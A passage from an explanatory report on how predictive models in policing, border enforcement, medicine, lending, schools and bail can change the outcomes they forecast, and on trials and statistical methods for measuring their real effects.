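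The algorithm predicted crime more accurately than the analyst. In the Southwest division, on days when officers did not have the algorithm's map, its squares contained 4.7% of the crimes. The analyst's squares contained 2.1% on the corresponding days, and random squares would have contained 1%. In two districts of Kent, England, where officers never saw either map, the algorithm predicted 1.4 and 1.7 times as many crimes as the analyst.

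It is less clear whether better forecasts reduced crime. The trial is known for a 7.4% reduction, but this figure compares average patrols in the algorithm's squares with no such patrols, not the algorithm with the analysts. Mohler and colleagues estimated it from the relationship between patrol time and crime. On algorithm days, every 1,000 minutes of patrol was associated with about one fewer crime. The estimate for analyst days was about half as large and not statistically significant, but the difference between the two estimates is well within their margins of error.

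Patrol time was also not assigned at random. Officers have less time to spare on days with many crimes, so patrol time would tend to fall as crime rose even if patrols deterred nobody. The fairest comparison is between algorithm days and analyst days, which were assigned at random. The Foothill division had 5.6 crimes a day on both kinds of day, and North Hollywood had 8.7 on algorithm days and 8.9 on analyst days. Five of the seven authors owned stock in PredPol, and two had founded it.

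A randomised experiment in Shreveport, Louisiana, also found no statistically significant drop in property crime from patrols guided by forecasts. It involved only a few police districts, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

PredPol's founders later used the Los Angeles data to check for racial bias, comparing arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days. The Markup reports that they found about the same overall arrest rate for people of colour on both. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts it replaced. But the analysts were working from much the same police records, so both could have the same bias. Comparing alternating days is also a poor test for a feedback loop, because the records from both kinds of day go into the same database and the loop may take years to build up.

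The same journalists later checked PredPol's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, against reported crimes and found that very few forecasts were followed by a matching crime. This result isn't directly comparable to the Los Angeles figures, because it is the share of marked squares where a crime followed, whereas Mohler and colleagues counted the share of crimes that fell inside marked squares. In Southwest, the algorithm's squares contained 46 crimes over 117 days on which officers did not use them. At 40 squares a day, that is about one crime per 100 squares, even though the algorithm did nearly five times better than chance. A low hit rate is normal when a square is the size of a city block and a forecast lasts 12 hours. But officers sent to a marked square will almost always find nothing, and an officer who expects crime there may treat the people they meet as suspects.

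### When patrols prevent the crimes they were sent to find

The urn model assumes that patrols don't affect the amount of crime. If they deter crime, the forecast used to assign them becomes self-negating. Good evidence shows that intensive patrols deter crime. Mohler and colleagues cite an experiment in Philadelphia in which officers patrolled high-crime areas on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Those areas had 23% fewer crimes than similar areas without the patrols. The Los Angeles patrols were much less intensive, with officers spending an average of 31 minutes a day in each square.

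Mohler and colleagues saw signs of deterrence in the forecasts' accuracy. In Southwest, the algorithm's squares contained 4.7% of crimes (46 of 986) when officers did not have the map and 3.9% (38 of 981) when they did. A self-negating forecast would produce this pattern, and a department that judged the software by how many crimes it predicted would rate it lower because patrols had prevented some of them. But the difference could easily be due to chance.

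Recorded crime can still rise when patrols deter offences, as in the earlier example of two districts. Whether it does depends largely on how many crimes residents report. In the invented example below, extra patrols reduce two kinds of crime by 10% each.

| | Burglary | Drug offences |
|---|---|---|
| Offences a month before extra patrols | 100 | 100 |
| Share that residents report | 50% | 2% |
| Recorded before extra patrols | 50 | 2 |
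| Offences a month with extra patrols | 90 | 90 |
| Share of the unreported ones that officers discover | 2% | 5% |
| Recorded with extra patrols | 46 | 6 |

Recorded burglaries fall, so the next forecast is lower and some patrols move elsewhere. Burglary may then rise again, much as patients started returning to hospital when a retrained model ended their follow-up care. Recorded drug offences triple, so the next forecast is higher and more patrols arrive, even though drug crime has fallen. Critics who warn of runaway feedback may therefore be right about drug offences, while developers who say their software relies on reported crime may be right about burglary. A department can avoid much of the problem by forecasting only crimes that victims usually report.

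Even those reports depend partly on patrols. People may report more when an officer is nearby, or less if they distrust the police. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that treating reports as unaffected by where officers go is a strong assumption. PredPol's forecasts changed slowly, partly because they used a year of records. In Southwest, 62% of the algorithm's squares were still marked 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analyst's. If patrols do affect what residents report, the effect has time to build up in the same few places.

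### Drivers flagged as suspicious

American police departments are quickly adopting AI for tasks such as drafting reports and analysing evidence, according to *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026). *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) revealed how the US Border Patrol uses controversial forecasts to choose which cars to stop, including many far from any border. Cameras photograph number plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles with unusual routes, such as a quick trip to the border region and back. Agents can then ask local police to stop the car. The police find a minor traffic offence to justify the stop, question the driver and often search the car.

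Some Border Patrol teams also use financial data. *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) identified two "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams", based in Spokane, Washington, and Laredo, Texas. In May 2026, after a tip from the Spokane team, a highway patrol officer in Montana stopped Kyle Olson, supposedly because something was obstructing the car's number plate. Olson was carrying cannabis products and now faces drug charges. The Border Patrol's parent agency has refused to say how it got the financial records, according to EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*.

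Private companies sell similar tools to local police. Stanley (2026), in *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that the camera company Flock Safety advertised a system that alerts police to suspicious travel patterns. Some departments already use a newer Flock system that can search license plate data together with arrest records and case files. An arrest that follows a flag could therefore make the person look more suspicious in the next search.

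Nobody has published an error rate for these flags, and accounts from the people involved differ widely. A former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that 85% of stops turned up contraband once the agent had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another region knew of no successful seizure based on plate patterns alone. A Texas sheriff's deputy who searched Alek Schott's car on a Border Patrol tip and found nothing said "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". Schott's lawyers took this to mean that most such searches find nothing. Schott sued and won before a Texas jury. According to Stanley, the lawyers say the same county stopped thousands of other drivers in this way.

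The records that could settle the matter are incomplete. A search that finds drugs leads to a court case and leaves a file, but when a search finds nothing, the driver leaves, usually without learning about the flag. Police reports often hide the Border Patrol's part in the stop, so an outsider can't identify the failed tips. Officers also don't search unflagged drivers' cars on the same roads, so even a reliable hit rate would not show whether the algorithm does better than an officer's guess.

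The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees the Border Patrol, avoids classifying its AI tools as high-risk by arguing that a person reviews their output. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) calls this defence a fallacy. In these stops, the agent who reviews a route already knows the algorithm has flagged it, and the officer on the road may know only that federal agents find the car suspicious.

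A stop can also create the evidence that seems to justify it. In February 2025, police in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small trucking company, at the Border Patrol's request. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash, which the company's owner said came from customers. Prosecutors never brought charges. The Border Patrol does not disclose how it measures success or whether the results of stops feed back into its algorithm, but if it counts arrests as successes, this stop would be recorded as a correct prediction.

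## Why a harmful predictor can pass its accuracy checks

Developers usually test a medical forecasting model's accuracy on past patients, and experts often advise hospitals to keep testing it once it is in use. Most of these tests measure discrimination, using the AUC. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can have a good AUC both before and after a hospital adopts it, even though using it makes patients worse off.

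The paper's main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to give it only to the patients it expects to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre treats the patients who don't benefit and turns away those who would. The gap in survival between the two groups widens, and the model's predictions separate them better than before.

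Doctors use forecasts this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite it as an example of the practice but don't claim that it has harmed anyone.

### Twenty more deaths and a higher AUC

Suppose a hospital has two groups of 100 patients and has always treated everyone. A model fitted to its records forecasts 80% survival for the first group and 50% for the second, matching their past survival rates. The hospital then adopts a cutoff of 60% and stops treating the second group.

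| | First group survivors | Second group survivors | Total survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Nobody treated | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Only the first group treated | 80 | 30 | 110 |

When a model gives only two distinct forecasts, its AUC (with ties counting as half) is the average of the share of survivors who were in the higher-scoring group and the share of deaths that were in the lower-scoring group. Before the change, these shares were 80 of 130 and 50 of 70, for an AUC of 0.66. Afterwards, they were 80 of 110 and 70 of 90, so the AUC rose to 0.75 even though 20 more patients died.

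The AUC depends on which patients die as well as how many. If the hospital had treated only the second group, 110 patients would also have survived (60 and 50), but the AUC would have fallen to 0.55. If the hospital could treat only 100 patients, the same number would survive whichever group it chose, but the AUC would be much higher for the choice that agrees with the forecast.

The new records also don't show whether treatment helps the first group. If 80% of that group would survive without it, as with the slow-growing tumours, the records would look the same, but the hospital could have saved 20 lives by treating the second group instead.

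The same thing can happen in lending. Suppose a lender charges everyone 8% interest, and 5% of one group and 10% of another default. It then adopts a model and charges the second group 15%, which raises that group's default rate to 16%, as in the example at the start of this report. The model's AUC rises from 0.59 to 0.65 because the higher interest rate has widened the gap between the groups' default rates.

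### What a change in the AUC means

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model and its cutoff self-fulfilling if the AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This differs from the ordinary meaning because the forecast percentages need not come true. In the example, the model forecast 50% survival for the second group, but 30% survived. The researchers call a model harmful to a group if the group's outcomes are worse than under the previous policy.

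Their theorem covers a simple setting in which a model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Now they treat only patients whose forecast is above a cutoff, so patients in one feature group are treated and those in the other are not. The mix of patients stays the same, and neither outcome is certain in either group.

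The past policy treated both groups the same and the new one treats only one of them, so treatment changes for only one group. If treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the change must widen the gap between their outcome rates, either because the group with the higher forecast gains treatment and its rate rises, or because the group with the lower forecast loses treatment and its rate drops. Both changes raise the AUC. If the predicted outcome is survival, the first saves lives and the second causes deaths. The model is therefore both self-fulfilling and harmful if everyone used to get a helpful treatment and the group with the worse forecast loses it.

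Within this setting, someone who knows the past policy can work out from the AUC whether the model did harm.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Past policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
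| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

A higher AUC means harm in two rows of the table and benefit in the other two. The table omits the model's accuracy on past patients because the harm depends on what the treatment does, and a model fitted to patients who all had the same treatment contains no information about the treatment's effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend using the table only when a hospital has adopted a model without a proper trial, to work out afterwards whether the model did harm.

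The 2023 preprint *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* also reports simulations that test whether harmful cases need extreme assumptions. In one group, treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome by between 0.4 and 2.5, and the effect could differ in the other group. Harmful models with a higher AUC appeared even when treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Moderate effects are therefore enough to produce such models, but the simulations don't measure how many models in real hospitals are harmful.

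### Calibration as an alarm

A calibration check would have revealed the problem in the two-group example, because the model forecast 50% survival for the second group and 30% survived. But according to van Amsterdam and colleagues, researchers assess calibration much less often than discrimination.

A hospital that notices the gap may still respond badly. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent records, which would lower the second group's forecast to 30%. That is still below the cutoff, so the group would stay untreated and 30% would survive again.

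| | Original model, past patients | Original model, in use | Retrained model, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the second group | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Survival in the second group | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| AUC | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Squared error | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.185 |
| Deaths among 200 patients | 70 | 90 | 90 |

The retrained model does at least as well as the original on every measure of accuracy, but the second group's survival has not recovered. The model is calibrated and performatively stable, so further retraining will not change it. The squared error did not reveal the harm at the start either, because it is 0.25 for a 50% forecast whether the patient lives or dies.

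If the hospital combined equal numbers of old and new records, the model would forecast 40% survival for the second group, which is still below the cutoff. The hospital could find the harm by comparing the group's survival before and after the change, but only if it had kept the old records and noted who received treatment. The comparison could also mislead if something else changed at the same time, such as a new drug becoming available.

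### When good calibration means that nothing changed

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a second theorem, about models that fit past data perfectly. Such a model stays calibrated after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment decision stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the predicted outcome. This follows from a simple equation:

change in a group's outcome rate = change in the share treated × effect of treatment

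In the second group, treatment raises survival by 20 percentage points and the share treated falls from 100% to zero, so survival drops by 20 points. The model forecast the old survival rate, so its forecast is now 20 points too high. The forecast could stay right only if the share treated did not change or treatment had no effect on survival.

"When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies" concludes that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for making decisions. That goes a little too far, because the theorem shows only that the model has not changed the outcome it predicts. A cancer centre might use survival forecasts to spare patients a treatment with serious side effects. If the treatment has no effect on survival, stopping it would leave the forecasts calibrated and could leave the patients better off.

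The proof also requires that no two groups receive the same forecast. Suppose two equally large groups both have 50% survival with treatment, so the model forecasts 50% for both. The hospital then withdraws treatment from both groups. If survival falls to 30% in one group and rises to 70% in the other, because the treatment was harming the second group, half of these patients still survive. The model stays calibrated even though decisions based on it greatly changed survival in both groups.

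The meaning of good calibration in a validation study therefore depends on whether doctors were using the model. Before adopting a model, hospitals often want to see it tested on patients elsewhere. If the doctors there ignore the model and treat patients as before, good calibration shows that the forecasts hold under the old treatment policy, but not what will happen once doctors use the model. If the doctors act on the model, good calibration suggests that it made no difference to the outcome. Neither result shows that patients benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that American and European drug regulators have the same problem, because their guidance on monitoring medical AI centres on predictive performance.

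### Successful models that appear to fail

A good model can also look bad. Suppose the hospital that offers follow-up care to patients likely to return after discharge has 100 high-risk patients, 40% of whom would return without it, and 100 low-risk patients, 10% of whom would. Follow-up cuts the rate in the high-risk group to 15%. The number of patients who return falls from 50 to 25, but the AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.56. If follow-up cut the rate to 10%, the AUC would be 0.50, the same as for random scores. At 5%, it would be 0.41, which is worse than random.

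Lenert, Matheny and Walsh wrote in 2019 that the more a model and the care it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* similarly warns that using a model can invalidate its forecasts, because developers built the model from data in which nobody was acting on it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this as a possible reason for poor results such as those outside researchers found when they tested a widely used sepsis model in 2021. A model can also score badly because it works poorly in new hospitals, and a low AUC alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

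If the hospital withdraws the readmission model because of its low AUC, the high-risk group's return rate goes back to 40%, as it did when retraining ended the follow-up.

If a calibration error occurs in the group whose treatment changed, and nothing else changed, the direction of the error shows whether the model helped or harmed. In the survival example, more patients died than the model forecast, while in the readmission example, fewer patients returned than it forecast. A monitoring system that reports only the size of the error omits this information.

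Advice on monitoring doesn't always make this distinction. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) advises teams to rule out faults in the data supply first, but then always to retrain after a significant and sustained loss of performance. The readmission model would meet that condition because it worked. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the precise cause before refining a model, and *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) treats retraining as one option after such an investigation.

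Retraining is often the right response, because the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of use. The AUC of a model that was never retrained fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838. The study compared retraining schedules by accuracy, which is reasonable when outside changes cause the decline. Fybish and Susnjak call outside changes exogenous and changes caused by the model endogenous. A falling AUC can't show which kind of change caused it, so the hospital also needs a record of who received extra care because of a forecast.

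### Why updating a model introduces bias

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) explains the problem with replacing a model that doctors already act on. The first model estimates the risk for a patient with certain features. The second is fitted to later records, so it estimates the risk for a patient with those features whose doctor has seen the first model's forecast. Once the hospital removes the first model, doctors no longer see that forecast, so the second model's estimates describe conditions that no longer hold.

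One of their examples is a drug that raises the risk of an emergency admission. Suppose 30% of patients who take it are admitted, compared with 10% of those who don't. The first model predicts the higher risk, so doctors take their patients off the drug. The next set of records pairs features from before the doctors acted with outcomes from afterwards. Patients listed as taking the drug now have a 10% admission rate, so the second model assigns the drug no added risk. If it replaces the first, doctors leave the next patients on the drug and 30% of them are admitted.

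Better statistical methods don't solve the problem. Liley and colleagues found that repeatedly replacing a model can make the forecasts alternate forever, even when each new model estimates the current risk perfectly. The forecasts can also settle, but generally not at the point that gives the fewest bad outcomes for the money spent. Liley and colleagues also constructed a case in which a method that would be more accurate if nobody intervened performs worse in use, so a hospital might reject a real improvement.

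Scotland's national health system has had to deal with this problem. Since 2012–13, family doctors there have had access to the third version of SPARRA, a score for the risk of emergency admission that the public health agency calculates every month for almost the whole population. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth version, built from the records of about 4.8 million people. The fourth version predicted better than the third. Among the 50,000 people it ranked highest, about 4,000 more later had an emergency admission or died than among the third version's top 50,000.

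But those records came from years when doctors could already see the older score. If they gave extra care to patients with some risk factor, that factor would look less dangerous in the new model's data. Replacing the old score could then take away the care that had been protecting those patients. Liley and colleagues therefore suggest showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher. If the old score gives a patient a 40% risk and the new one gives 25% because similar patients received help, the doctor would still see 40%. Showing the higher score slightly worsens the AUC and calibration, and some patients whose risk really has fallen will get a score that is too high. The study did not measure how much doctors' use of the old score had changed admissions, so the size of the danger is unknown.

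A simulation gives some idea of how large the effect could be. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes how Vaid and colleagues used 130,000 critical care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston to simulate doctors acting on models that predict death or acute kidney injury. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time in clinical settings* (2023) reports that a model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly does not flag, so a loss means more false alarms.

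One model can also distort another's training data. When doctors use a model to predict and prevent kidney injury, they also prevent some deaths, so a new model for predicting death is trained on data that includes patients the kidney model helped to save. In the simulation, such a model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the hospital used both models at once, each reduced the other's accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital that checks only whether a model's own forecasts influenced its training data would miss this. The simulation relied on assumptions about how doctors would respond, and the ranges are wide partly because the results depend on how often doctors followed the forecasts and how well the treatment worked.

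### Beyond two groups

Real models rarely fit the assumptions of the AUC theorem. They use many features, often continuous ones such as age or blood pressure, and doctors were already treating some patients and not others before they had the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to future work, along with harm to groups defined by features that the model doesn't use. Their simulations do include treatments that help one group and hurt the other, a case for which the theorem provides no general result.

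Liley and colleagues allow continuous features and repeated updates, and the theory of performative prediction is even more general, but neither shows when a higher AUC means harm. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) study when it is possible to estimate the effect of deploying a model before seeing any outcomes under the new policy. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have extended the AUC theorem to continuous features or selective past treatment.

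The table of harms and benefits can be wrong with as few as three groups. Suppose a hospital treats everyone, and survival is 70% in a group of 20 patients, 60% in a second group of 100 and 30% in a third group of 100. The hospital then adopts a cutoff of 65% and withdraws treatment from the two larger groups. Survival in the second group falls to 30%, while survival in the third group stays at 30% because the treatment never helped them. The AUC falls from 0.67 to 0.57, because the model still ranks the second group above the third although their survival is now the same. According to the table, this fall in AUC means that patients benefited, but 30 more patients died.

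## Measuring what a predictor does to outcomes

To find out whether a model helps or harms patients, a hospital needs to know how they would have fared without it. Researchers estimate this from otherwise similar patients whose care did not involve the model. The most reliable way to form this comparison group is to assign patients to it at random.

### Randomising who sees the score

In the simplest trial, a computer shows decision-makers the score in a random half of cases and hides it in the rest. Apart from chance, any difference in outcomes between the halves is the effect of showing these decision-makers this score, including the cases where they ignore it.

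Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran such a trial at a child protection agency in Colorado. Teams of about five social workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. The model used a family's past records to predict whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. For 17 months from November 2020, the teams could see scores only for families chosen by lottery. The trial covered 4,681 children.

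Where teams could see the scores, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. They also did better on an index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, though that result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left them more time to discuss the new allegation. Checking whether workers followed the score would not have revealed this benefit.

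The choice of outcome also mattered because the model predicts removal from home, which the agency decides. A high score could lead to an investigation and then to the removal it predicted. Hospital admissions are much less exposed to this problem. Grimon and Mills also started counting visits 30 days after the lottery, because an investigation can send a child to a doctor.

A risk score can change decisions without changing outcomes. In *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) tested a risk score for people awaiting trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court commissioners saw the score in a random half of first hearings, where they decide whether an arrested person must pay cash bail to go free. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45% were released without cash bail when commissioners saw the score, compared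 with 58% when they didn't. But new criminal activity followed in 28% of all cases with the score and 27% without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Griffin and colleagues think the score sorted people poorly by risk and that bail deterred few of them. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay it. In the group rated 5, a shift of 13 percentage points in decisions would therefore change the crime rate by at most 0.65 points (13% of five points). A trial would need about 73,000 cases in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that change, so the result may be due as much to bail's small effect as to the score's poor sorting.

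Hospitals have stronger evidence for CONCERN, an early-warning score that uses nurses' records to flag patients who may be getting worse. NEJM Journal Watch reports a trial that randomised 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the score, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. The researcher Sarah Rossetti says in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system would not work without nurses' expert judgement. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* argues that the success of such systems may depend on the whole chain from detection to treatment as well as on accuracy. A hospital with too few staff to answer the alerts might not get the same benefit.

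### Choosing what to randomise

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomize by case, by decision-maker and by cluster of decision-makers, such as a hospital unit. It also considers whether a trial measured how the effect changes as people keep using the algorithm. When a trial randomizes by case, a judge who has seen many scores may learn what drives them and apply that knowledge when the score is hidden. Decisions made with and without the score then become more alike, and the trial underestimates the algorithm's effect.

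Randomising clusters reduces this problem but gives less precise results, because patients in the same unit share staff and routines. The CONCERN trial had about 810 patients per unit. If a thousandth of the variation in deaths lay between units, its 60,000 patients would provide about as much information as 33,000 randomised individually. Researchers can also randomise days, as in the Los Angeles policing trial.

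People who return also make it harder to maintain a comparison group. Grimon and Mills kept each family in its original group whenever someone reported it again. If they had randomized families again at each report, a family reported twice would have had a 75% chance of being in the group with visible scores at least once, and the comparison group would have gradually disappeared.

Without a lottery, hospitals often compare the periods before and after a launch. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes a study of 23,132 patients in 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health reports that deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after it introduced a deterioration score. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures but by 18% after adjustment for patients' risk, so part of the improvement probably came from a change in the mix of patients.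 Adjustment can't remove the effect of changes that nobody measured, such as better staffing.

### Trying cases the model would reject

A lottery over who sees the score reveals little about applicants whom the lender would refuse with or without it. To learn about them, the lender needs to explore by lending to some applicants the model would reject.

Suppose a lender would refuse 1,000 applicants whose forecast default risk averages 25%. It instead approves 100 of them at random, and 12 default. The estimated default rate for the whole group is 12%, with a standard error of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100), or about three percentage points. If the 25% forecast were right, 12 or fewer defaults would occur in only about one in a thousand experiments like this.

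The lender now knows that its forecast was too high, but it doesn't yet know whether it should lend to these people. By the earlier formula, at 15% interest over the life of the loan, it breaks even when 13% default. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 6% to 18%, so the loans could make or lose money. Cutting the standard error to half a percentage point would take about 4,200 loans. The estimate also applies only at the interest rate the lender charged. To learn how default varies with the interest rate, the lender would have to randomize the rate as well.

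The 100 loans represent 1,000 people, so when the lender adds them to its file, it has to weight each case by the inverse of its *propensity*, the probability that the lender would select it. Suppose the lender also approved 1,000 applicants with low forecasts, of whom 50 defaulted.

| | Loans | Defaults | Probability of approval | Weight | Applicants represented | Defaults represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
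| Low forecast | 1,000 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 50 |
| High forecast | 100 | 12 | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Total | 1,100 | 62 | | | 2,000 | 170 |

The default rate is 5.6% in the unweighted file and 8.5% in the weighted file, and the weighted rate is an estimate for all 2,000 applicants. To train a model, the analyst multiplies each loan's error by its weight before adding up the errors. This works because a refused applicant has a one-in-ten chance of entering the file and counts ten times if selected, so each applicant counts once on average. In the toy example at the start of this report, a lender never learned that the applicants it rejected would all have repaid. Exploring and weighting this way would lead it back to the model that gives everyone a loan.

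Large weights make the estimate noisy. If the lender had explored only one applicant in a hundred, each explored loan would have a weight of 100, and a single default would add five points to the estimated rate for all applicants. The lender could explore more often near the cutoff, where mistakes cost less, as long as it records each applicant's probability of approval. Weighting cannot correct for applicants who had no chance of approval.

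A researcher can use the same lottery to measure how a loan affects the borrower. A year later, they could compare the credit scores or employment of applicants who got loans through the lottery with those of the 900 who were still refused.

A drug company could explore hospitals in the same way. Suppose it has passed over 200 hospitals with a forecast of two patients each. It opens the trial at ten of them, chosen at random, and they enrol 60 patients, an average of six each. The standard error from chance alone is about 0.8, and differences between hospitals would increase it. Even so, the forecast of two was probably much too low. Six may also be an underestimate if the hospitals lost research staff while they were not being used. But if some of those patients would otherwise have enrolled at a nearby site, the trial gained fewer than 60.

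### Cutoffs and the Wisconsin schools

A cutoff can provide a comparison without an experiment. If a school gives extra help to students whose forecast chance of graduating is below 75%, students at 74.9% and 75.1% are nearly identical but receive different treatment. A jump in the graduation rate at the cutoff then measures the effect of falling below it rather than above it. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It requires that nothing else changes at the cutoff and that nobody can move a student's forecast across it.

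*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). The system estimated each middle school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. The state advised schools to attend to high-risk students first, hoping the forecasts would be self-negating.

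The scores ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80 across about 215,000 eighth graders. Nearly 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students.

The effect on graduation was much less certain. The researchers compared 1,888 students whose adjusted scores were within one percentage point of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 11.6. Being labeled moderate rather than low risk raised the chance by an estimated 2.2 points, again with an interval that included zero. A gain of five points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also consistent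 with no gain.

These figures measure the effect of a label, not of tutoring or counselling. If a quarter of newly labelled students received help that raised their chance of graduating by 20 percentage points, the label's average effect would be five points. The estimate also covers only students near the cutoff, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if the state moved the cutoff substantially.

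DEWS scores underestimated students' chances of graduating by more than effective help for flagged students could explain. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, white students had scores of about 35% and non-white students about 60%. If help raised graduation rates by five points, it would account for little of either gap. Because of the difference in scores, a school working down the list would also reach white students before non-white students who were equally likely to drop out.

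Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual forecasts at all. They fitted one model to everything known about each student and another only to facts about schools and districts, such as size and local income. The graduation rate among the 11% of students rated most at risk was 61% for the first model and 68% for the second. If help raised each selected student's chance of graduating by five percentage points, either model's list would lead to about 360 more graduates in a grade of 65,000.

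This assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. Targeting by school also misses struggling students in successful districts. Still, the comparison suggests that Wisconsin's main difficulty was finding help that works, since it could already identify students who needed it. Two earlier randomised trials, which Perdomo and colleagues review, are consistent with this. One assigned early-warning systems to about half of 73 schools and found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. The other, in 41 schools, had similar results.

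### Estimating the missing outcomes from past decisions

When there is no lottery or cutoff, analysts can compare past cases that were alike but received different decisions. Suppose nurses followed up with 100 of 200 discharged patients, usually the sicker ones.

| | Followed up | Of whom returned | Not followed up | Of whom returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
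| Mild illness | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 16 (20%) |
| All patients | 100 | 26 (26%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

Follow-up cut the return rate by 20 points among severe cases and 10 among mild ones, for an average of 15, although it appears useless in the bottom row. Weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the decision they received gives the same answer. Many researchers combine these weights with a model of outcomes because, given enough data, the estimate is then correct if either the weights or the model is right.

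This method requires a record of whatever influenced the decision. If the nurses could see who was severely ill but the file didn't record it, the analyst would have only the bottom row of the table. Past decisions must also vary. If nurses had followed up every severe case, the file would have no data on severe cases without follow-up.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) had unusually complete records for *Triage Score*. In four Utah counties, judges make the first bail decision from a paper file without meeting the defendant. The researchers obtained the same material, including the officer's written account of the arrest, which they converted into numbers with a language model, so they could argue that they had seen everything the judge saw. By contrast, a doctor who examines a patient or a loan officer who interviews an applicant usually learns things that never reach the file.

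Imai and colleagues use such records to estimate what would happen under each possible decision. An ordinary risk score gives only the chance of rearrest if a judge releases someone without cash bail. Two groups might each have a 30% chance, which bail would cut to 10% in one group and leave unchanged in the other. Both groups would get the same score, although bail would reduce rearrests only in the first. Counterfactual predictions can also inform public debate about what a score is for (see the section on choosing what the predictor should serve).

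The Utah study was also a randomised trial. It covered 9,855 cases and used the same kind of score as in Dane County. Judges imposed cash bail against the score's recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they could not see the score, compared with 46.1% when they could. Whether this was an improvement depends partly on values. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the burden of cash bail, the more often they found it better to show judges the score.

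### Learning from recorded predictions

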